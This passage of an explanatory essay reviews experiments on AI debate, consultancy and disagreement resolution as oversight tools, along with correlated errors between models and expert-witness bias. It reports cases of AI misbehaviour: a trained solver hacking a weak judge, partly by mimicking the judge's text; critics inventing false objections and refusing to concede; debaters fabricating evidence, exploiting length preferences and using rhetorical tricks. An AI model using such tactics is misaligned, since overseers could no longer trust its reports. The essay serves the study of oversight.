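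| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The last two columns show that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three pairings where debate first succeeded, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time. Answering an opponent may still help, but one answer was enough here, since the critic's opening already responded to the proposer's solution. The manager might learn as much from A's report and a single objection by B as from two briefs and two replies.

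In the maths rows, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone, because the defence persuaded them to approve wrong answers. With gpt-oss, debate scored 6 points more than consultancy but no more than the solution alone, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the defence. Debate clearly beats the solution alone in four of the eight pairings.

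### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A critic that is no better than the judge adds nothing, however well it writes. Second, the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

To measure checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached a correct verdict and counted how often it had worked something out for itself. After a debate, the judges in the three successful pairings had done so in at least 91% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge on code had done so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

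Their later figures cast some doubt on the second condition. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 88% when the critic was right but only 47% when the critic was wrong, even though this judge appeared to check nearly everything. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's behaviour is "rubber stamping". In the successful pairings, judges that had seen the critic scored within three points of the critic.

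If that is right, the manager would do about as well by adopting B's opinion without reading further. She would benefit because B is a good reviewer, not because the arguments helped her find the truth. She would also have no protection when B is wrong.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment, raised two objections to this work. One was that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate could score better merely by making the judge agree less often. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect could account for about one of the 14 points on code. Measured by plain accuracy, debate led by about 11 points in each logic pairing, 8 on code with the larger Qwen models, and 3 to 5 in the two successful maths pairings.

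His other objection, which is harder to answer, was that the procedure sounded less like debate than like a grader with some extra help, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. The experiment therefore supports asking for an independent criticism, but is weaker evidence about advisers who must beat each other.

### People who start with the wrong belief

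The judges of the science fiction stories had no opinions beforehand, but real supervisors often have them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 68 judges with existing views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical of the mainstream. Each judge said whether a factual claim was true, heard either two GPT-4o models argue about it or one model defend an assigned answer, and then decided again. The models could cite reference sources.

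Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics, though the 5-point difference was not statistically significant. Debate mainly helped judges who were right to begin with keep their correct answers. Among mainstream judges, 23% of consultancies turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

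The consultant's assigned answer was again wrong about half the time. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and about 37% when it was wrong. If judges had treated it the same way, a consultant that was right 70% of the time would have produced about the same accuracy as debate, and a better consultant would have produced higher accuracy. So if A and B are both right nine times in ten, the manager might make fewer mistakes by listening to one of them than by hearing them argue opposite sides.

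Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge who believed everything would be very accurate with today's models, which mostly choose to tell the truth, but would provide no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an adviser does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives an honest adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest adviser's answer 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two, about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that an adviser gains no advantage from honesty.

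One experiment measured how much different procedures reward honesty, using 100 school maths problems and giving calculators to some of the advisers but not to the judge. Debate rewarded honesty the most. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone, and the number of turns in the debate made no significant difference. The experiment was small and used only one judge model, but the measure suits anyone who intends to train an adviser on the judge's verdicts, because the adviser will learn whatever the judge rewards.

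### Human judges and AI judges compared

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate helped human judges. The study collected 507 judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific claim, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

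Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the fairest comparison may be between the final figures, which are about 9 points apart. Each of the five conditions had only about a hundred people, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers.

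The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The AI judges mostly knew the right answer before the debate, while most of the human judges did not, so a bad argument could lower the models' accuracy more.

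Carro and colleagues tried to remove that difference by instructing half the AI judges to hold the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50% to 60% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 51%. Claude judges with the false belief became slightly less accurate, and those with the true belief became slightly more accurate. But a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may only be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how much AI judges would resist changing their beliefs in practice.

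In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. The two experiments used different models and questions, and Rahman and colleagues' debaters had sources to cite. A developer who plans to replace human judges with a model should therefore test that model on the kind of question it will judge.

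Carro and colleagues also put several judges on the same debate. When groups of people voted afterwards, with more confident people's votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Talking it over after the debate didn't help. Requiring AI judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority were talked out of the right answer. Discussion did help panels of seven AI judges built from different models. These AIs were judges, not advisers, but the consensus result is a reason to be wary of any procedure that requires a joint answer from copies of one model.

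### Training against a weak judge

All the experiments so far used models without further training. Training the advisers is a much harder test, because it gives them thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Training models to win debates made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. Because the models had to defend assigned answers, the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead them to choose better ones.

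Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that on competition mathematics. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training one model on the verdicts of another.) They trained a model of roughly the strength of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used the smaller Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They compared three ways of rewarding the solver:

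- The judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- The judge also reads a criticism of the solution. The same model plays solver and critic, and the critic gains whatever the solver loses.
- A program compares the final answer with the true one. This would be impossible on questions whose answers nobody knows, so it serves as a ceiling.

With the judge alone, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to hack the judge, partly by writing text that looked as if it came from the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and the solver's accuracy levelled off.

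The best accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain less important than the stability. A developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Khan and colleagues had also restricted their debaters after finding that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

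A 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors. B could describe the silent bank in two sentences, but might need a page to explain a fault that depends on the order in which three systems restart. Kenton and colleagues think it is essential to find a less restrictive rule, and that without some such rule, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that supports this view. It also trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker judge, and the solver's answers improved. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues think the results may have differed because the tasks differed in difficulty. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems, so it could find few real errors to point out, whereas theirs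 still had much to learn. They didn't test this explanation. Whether or not it is right, a critic rewarded only for successful attacks will learn to make false objections when it has no true ones to make.

Their own critic changed in a similar way. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But confirming a solution earned it no reward, so by the end it rarely conceded anything, even though agreeing with the other side would have been accurate in most cases. If B had the same training, the manager would learn very little from its objection, since B would object to every release.

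In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. The developer keeps only the solver after training, so false criticisms do not matter as long as the solver's answers are good. But the manager has to act on what B tells her, so a critic that is useful for training A may be a poor adviser to her.

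### Whether a weaker judge needs more argument

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge even weaker by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, a third turn in which the solver answered the critic made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. The third turn had not helped with the ordinary judge.

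This qualifies Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing. Their successful judges could usually test an objection themselves by working through a program or puzzle. A judge who can't do that may depend on A to point out that B's objection is false. The manager is more like the weakened judge, so she should probably let A reply. However, the evidence comes from a single experiment in which the critic often bluffed, so the reply may have helped mainly by exposing made-up objections that a more honest critic would not have raised.

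Persuading a judge of the truth is also harder than knowing it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade. Even if a reviewer is accurate, the manager may therefore still reach the wrong answer after reading its brief.

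### The comparison that is missing

These experiments varied the number of advisers, the number of turns, the judge, the word limit and the training. In all of them, the advisers argued without first agreeing on the facts.

Several researchers discouraged agreement. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to make this rarer. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, fearing that the two would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Those choices make sense in a test of argument, but they suppressed the behaviour that an agreed account depends on. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, but only with the whole solution, so it couldn't accept nine steps and dispute the tenth.

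The quotation test comes closest to comparing agreed facts with opposing arguments. It shows that AI judges can do better with undisputed facts alone than with facts and arguments together, at least when each side picks its own facts and software rejects invented ones. Nobody has repeated the test with a list of facts that both sides had to approve. Such a list might be more balanced than two partisan selections, or the side with the wrong answer might keep the decisive passage off it.

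Researchers could test this with the stories they already have by giving one group of judges an ordinary debate, a second group a list of passages signed by both debaters, and a third group the signed list followed by a debate about whatever remained in dispute. Besides counting correct verdicts, they should record how often the judges saw the passage that settles the question. If the second group did worse only when that passage was missing, the debaters' veto would be to blame. If it did worse even when it had the passage, judges need someone to explain why a fact matters.

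## AI experiments in which the advisers may come to agree

Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their instructions to stop debaters from conceding. Jiang and colleagues instead encourage concession, in a procedure they call disagreement resolution. As people do in double crux, two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their positions. The models try to agree on an answer rather than draft a shared statement of facts, so the experiment tests only part of what an agreed account involves.

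### How disagreement resolution works

1. Both advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons in four or five steps.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's answer and reasons. It lists every conflict it can find, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says who has the better argument on each.
3. Each adviser keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. It then rewrites its reasons and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
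4. They stop as soon as they give the same answer. Otherwise they go back to step 2, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. Its instructions tell it to look for consistent reasoning instead of relying on its own knowledge of the subject. It may reject an answer that both advisers support.

One problem was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and to identify which intermediate result the solution needs. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, although its solution, 3 × 7 + 3, never produces a 6 and leaves out one of the sevens. In the first turn, each model decided that the other had the better argument, so they swapped answers. In the second turn, they swapped back. In the third, Claude pointed out the missing seven and kept 3/7, GPT-4o switched to it, and the judge accepted it.

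The discussion eventually reached the crux, but partly by luck. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, both models would have answered 6 and the procedure would have stopped there.

### What the judges decided

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, the same advisers defended their initial answers for five rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

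| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| *The stronger adviser's first answer, with no judge* | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of question set, advisers and judge, and in eight the difference was too large to put down to chance. The judges gained nothing from debate beyond learning the advisers' two answers, because they did no better than tossing a coin between them, which would have been right 50% of the time.

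The last row shows that a judge who always followed the stronger adviser would have done better on average than one who used the new procedure and let the advisers talk. The judge didn't know which adviser was stronger, but the manager could find out by planting faults.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, dropping questions at random until each adviser was right about half the time. A judge who always followed the same adviser would then score about 50%. Across the twelve combinations, judges averaged about 59% with disagreement resolution and 42% with debate. Disagreement resolution therefore did more than let the stronger adviser prevail, which is the best evidence in its favour.

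The results were much worse for GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets. Claude's first answers were right 64% of the time, but after the discussion the judges were right only about 38% of the time. Under double consultancy, in which the advisers never spoke to each other, the judges were right about 57% of the time. The advisers had apparently talked each other out of the correct answer on more than half of these questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the judges may have struggled to follow a long exchange, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the judges only had to accept an agreed answer.

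The advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. Jiang and colleagues tested three judges, using only the first pair of advisers. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the judge that did worst unaided, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two.

### Agreement traps

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 completed cases. The accuracy figures imply that both advisers were wrong in more than a third of these agreements. The judge was allowed to reject a consensus but did so only twice, so it approved over 200 wrong answers.

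This rate would not apply to ordinary use, because Jiang and colleagues excluded every question on which the advisers agreed from the start. Many of those answers would have been right, but any shared mistakes would have reached the judge without discussion.

The advisers' confidence would not have helped the judge spot the traps. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, then squared the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a perfect score is zero. The advisers scored about 0.1 on moves that left them with the right answer and about 0.5 on moves that left them with the wrong one.

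Jiang and colleagues conclude that the advisers were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth and badly calibrated otherwise. A simpler explanation is that the advisers were equally confident either way. The four advisers' scores, weighted by how often each kind of move occurred, all fall between 0.24 and 0.27, and a model that answered "medium" every time would score 0.25.

### Three theorems

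Jiang and colleagues prove three results about when talking to advisers helps a judge.

Advice cannot be guaranteed to help unless at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. Suppose two poor advisers start out disagreeing, each is equally likely to be right, and they always settle on the first adviser's answer. A judge who would be right 70% of the time alone will be right only about half the time if they accept whatever the advisers agree on.

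The next theorem explains why the choice of judge mattered so little. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreement, its accuracy is roughly

P(both right) + q × P(still disagree),

where q is its chance of picking the right side of a remaining dispute. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 62% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 36%, and never agree in the other 2%. A judge who tosses a coin over the disputes will be right 63% of the time, and a judge who settles every dispute correctly will be right 64% of the time. The manager would gain far more by choosing better advisers than by studying the code.

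By the third theorem, a sufficiently weak judge does better with disagreement resolution than with debate, provided the advisers know how far to trust their own answers. A judge with no ability picks the right answer in half its debates by luck, so disagreement resolution does better if the advisers agree on the right answer more than half the time. Jiang and colleagues show that they do so in at least a fraction 1 − 8β of cases, where β is the worse adviser's confidence score at the end of the discussion. To guarantee more than half, β must be below 0.0625. Scores of around 0.25 are far too high for that, so the theorem does not explain the experimental result.

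### Sharing information without having to agree

Disagreement resolution asks advisers to share what they know and also to reach agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, separate these two aims. They had pairs of models check whether GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task contained an error, and compared three sets of instructions:

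- In competitive debate, each model tries to convince the judge of its assigned answer.
- In consensus-seeking debate, the models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree.
- In collaborative debate, each model still defends its own answer, but has to supply evidence the other has missed and accept its valid points. It must also name a possible flaw in its own argument. Software checks its quotations, and the judge reads the whole exchange.

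In the collaborative version, the models debate only when their first answers differ. They have a duty to concede, much like the duty Australian courts place on experts who testify together.

The table gives average F2 scores out of 100 over ten runs. F2 is like F1 but penalises a missed error more than a false alarm.

| Advisers (the first is also the judge) | Better adviser alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
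|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate came first among the three in every row, but it led consensus-seeking debate by at most 2.6 points. Seeking consensus helped slightly when the advisers were about equally good. When one adviser was much weaker, the stronger one sometimes gave up a correct judgment to reach agreement.

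About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that called every response faulty would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. Competitive debate scored badly largely because it missed many errors, so part of its deficit may reflect a greater readiness to approve responses. The judge was also the same model as one of the advisers, so the experiment did not test a weak judge.

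Chen and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts is more informative than the scores. Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Consensus-seeking models tended to repeat each other almost word for word, and when they disagreed at first, the answer they settled on depended little on which one was right. An independent rater found the largest share of well-supported claims in the collaborative debates.

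They also offer a mathematical argument against seeking consensus. The points on which two advisers agree are only part of what they said, so those points can't contain more information than the full exchange. An ideal judge therefore never does worse by reading the full exchange, and does better whenever a discarded disagreement would have changed the decision. But weak judges are not ideal, and Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than chance even with full debates to read.

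Chen and colleagues rank the three procedures, with collaboration best and competition worst. The ranking comes partly from their definitions, which assume the worst stable outcome for competition and the best one for the other two. They acknowledge that competition can be informative, as it was in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and their result shows only that competition alone does not guarantee that it will be.

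### Whether two models' agreement counts as two opinions

Agreement between A and B is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, but actual models share many of their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the effect. When two models have the same error rate p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

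p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong 4.5% of the time, and when they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 95% of the time instead of 99%.

That correlation comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

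Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes by dividing n, the number of judges, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Nine judges count as about 2.2 votes, and two reviewers with the same correlation would count as about 1.4. A larger panel would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Choosing reviewers from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while randomly chosen wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

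Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. So if the manager uses an AI model to choose between A and B, it may favour whichever reviewer makes mistakes similar to its own.

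Gorbett and colleagues tested how much pairing models from different families reduces the risk that both accept a false claim. They used 15 models from five families, and partly relied on reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading these verdicts, pairing different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models' individual accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family. In the models' written verdicts, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false on three of the question sets, compared with fewer than 3% on a set of simple facts.

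Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for a second opinion. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the test results, at least 80% of the model's answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is no longer current, and newer models would get more of these questions right, but the experiment shows that a model can be very consistent without being reliable.

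Models can also agree on an interpretation that people don't share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that pupils had in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human classification.

A second model can still help. Chen and colleagues calculated that if somebody could always tell which of two disagreeing models was right, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member, depending on the models and the task. The gain comes entirely from cases where the models disagree, so it matters whether they still disagree after they have talked.

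### A check for shared mistakes

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that can reveal some shared mistakes to a judge who does not know the answers. The judge asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." One of these must be false, so if both models accept both claims, the judge can tell that they have accepted the same falsehood, even without knowing any arithmetic.

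The manager could ask each reviewer whether the new software might ever charge a customer twice. In a separate conversation, she could ask each of them whether the software is certain never to do this. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, she knows their agreement on this point is worthless.

The test cannot catch models that are consistently wrong, because two reviewers who both reject the true claim and accept the false one give answers that look just like those of two reviewers who are right. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in writing. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would contradict itself less, so the test would expose fewer of its errors.

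### Giving way in discussion

The studies of correlated errors mostly looked at models that answered alone. Discussion can add further mistakes if models defer to one another. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let groups of three models read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. They then compared the group's majority vote with a vote on the models' first answers. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of questions.

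Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were small enough to be chance, but some were not. On a test of general knowledge, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. The exception was school mathematics, where six of the ten groups improved, perhaps because a model can check another's arithmetic more easily than its general knowledge.

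Wynn and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with a flawed argument rather than challenge it. These were small models, but larger ones do this too. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up a right answer in 25% of its moves and a wrong one in 21%. When they told an adviser to seek agreement, or to resist it, the judge's accuracy on one set of questions stayed between 67% and 68%, so the cause may not be simple sycophancy.

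The manager can easily protect herself by having A and B write down their verdicts before they confer. If one later changes its mind, she can ask which fact persuaded it. A log that shows two different reference numbers is a good reason to change a verdict, but a more confident restatement of the other reviewer's view is not.

### When one adviser is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they do not test this. Their experiments assume that the advisers are broadly honest.

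Their own data suggest that the two procedures may not be equally vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. When advisers held the right answer, Kimi abandoned it in 27% of its moves, Claude in 44%, GLM in 59% and GPT-4o in 86%. A dishonest adviser could exploit this by never conceding. If the honest adviser gives in, both report the same wrong answer, and the judge will almost certainly accept it. If the honest adviser holds out, the judge has to settle the dispute, as in a debate, and may still choose wrongly. The dishonest adviser therefore has two chances to win, compared with one in a debate. However, all the advisers in this experiment were trying to find the truth, and honest advisers might give way more or less often to a liar.

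None of these experiments gave a weak judge a briefing signed by two advisers, one of whom was trying to deceive the judge. Jiang and colleagues' advisers agreed on answers, Chen and colleagues' collaborative debaters never had to sign anything, and the studies of correlated errors did not involve deception. To test this, researchers could secretly reward one adviser when the judge decides wrongly, and require both advisers to sign a list of facts before the judge sees it. They would need to count how often the honest adviser signs something false and how often the dishonest one keeps the decisive fact off the list.

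## Where agreed facts reduce manipulation

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies of manipulation. An agreed account should offer some protection against tricks that work on judges who hear two opposing sides, if an opponent could delete those tricks from a shared text.

### Rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can sway people who judge AI debates. They had two language models debate four detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the guilty suspect and the other an innocent one. The judges had not read the stories. Each debater presented some facts, made its accusation and then answered the other's. They could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

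The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four tricks, and left the other side's text unchanged. Each of 369 people read one debate, with or without a trick, and named the culprit. The table shows how many percentage points each trick moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

| Trick | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Repositioned information the judge had already read so that it would dominate | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
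| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding words that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Wrote more and gave an additional reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With a shift of 8.6 points, judges who would otherwise have split evenly chose the manipulated side about 59% of the time. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, because at most about 80 people saw each one. The figure for extra length may also partly reflect the additional reason, which is not purely stylistic.

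Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies only to tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But a developer who rewards a model whenever an AI judge approves repeats much the same selection thousands of times.

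Only 30% of people could say which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the trick may have protected them. However, they named the side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it.

An opponent could remove most of this from a shared text. If A proposes the line "The hardened retry layer has undergone 412 rigorous validations", B can insist on "The change passes all 412 automated tests". The replacement keeps everything A could defend as fact and drops wording that might impress the manager.

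In Liu and colleagues' study, the debaters' openings were a little like agreed accounts because they contained facts without explicit interpretation, but the researchers chose each side's facts to favour that side. No judge read a neutral opening, so nobody knows whether one would have reduced the shift.

Their results also suggest that an agreed account protects the manager only on the points it settles. The debaters could not invent evidence, so the tricks worked even when every fact was true. If A and B sign a four-line account and then argue about how the bank treats repeated requests, A can still use all four tricks in that argument.

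An agreed list of facts might also direct the judge's attention to better evidence. Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. An agreed list would show that kind of evidence to every judge. But these judges chose what to concentrate on, so the difference may arise because people who are good at solving mysteries prefer physical evidence.

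### Experts who drift towards their side

An expert can also mislead a judge sincerely, by coming to believe whatever favors the side paying them. Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. Field studies have found that experts' opinions in real cases tend to match the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies cannot explain why. The experts may have changed their minds after being hired, or lawyers may have picked experts who already agreed with them, as Edmond suspected.

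In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated the two explanations by assigning experts to a side at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard measures of risk. According to the project report on Grantome, the experts were first trained thoroughly in the measures. Each then met an attorney who pretended to hire them and hinted at more paid work. They all received the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

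Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated that offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the difference was clearer on the less standardised of the two measures.

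In follow-up surveys, the experts who replied all agreed that drift was a problem in their field, yet most thought they were relatively free of it. The manager would therefore learn little by asking a reviewer whether it was biased. But she could easily repeat the experiment on an AI reviewer. She could give it the same changes twice, telling it once that it works for the team that wants the release and once that it works for the security team, and compare its verdicts.

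Joint reporting does not seem to correct the experts' own views. In the bank robbery experiment, the experts who testified together and remained as partisan as before had also written a joint report on where they agreed and disagreed. In the fuller results, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) found that the two sides' ratings of the defendant's responsibility differed by 1.87 standard deviations across both formats. The gap did not shrink between the experts' first reading of the evidence and their testimony.

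The experiment was small, with 93 people at the start and only 48 at the testimony stage. The experts also worked for the side they already favoured, so the gap combines their earlier beliefs with any effect of being hired. Even so, the result makes sense if drift comes largely from being hired, as *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* argues. That article favours remedies that remove the tie between expert and client, but a joint report keeps that tie.

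A joint report can still help the judge by showing her where the experts' scores have drifted apart. Suppose two experts each score an offender on twenty items, from 0 to 2 points per item, and their totals are 27 and 21. If the joint report shows that they agree on sixteen items, the judge knows that the whole six-point gap comes from the other four. She can then ask about those four instead of wondering which expert to trust.

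Drift may also affect which evidence an expert emphasises. Otzipka and Volbert gave an ambiguous child abuse case to 159 people with some training in assessing witnesses. Each participant believed they had been hired by the defence, by the alleged victim's lawyer or by the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But when participants listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defence chose more items that helped the defence than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. The gap was barely significant, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. A structured method, in which participants checked each item against three competing explanations, did not reduce it.

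An agreed account seems better suited to this problem because each expert can ask for the items the other left out. This is an inference, since all the participants worked alone.

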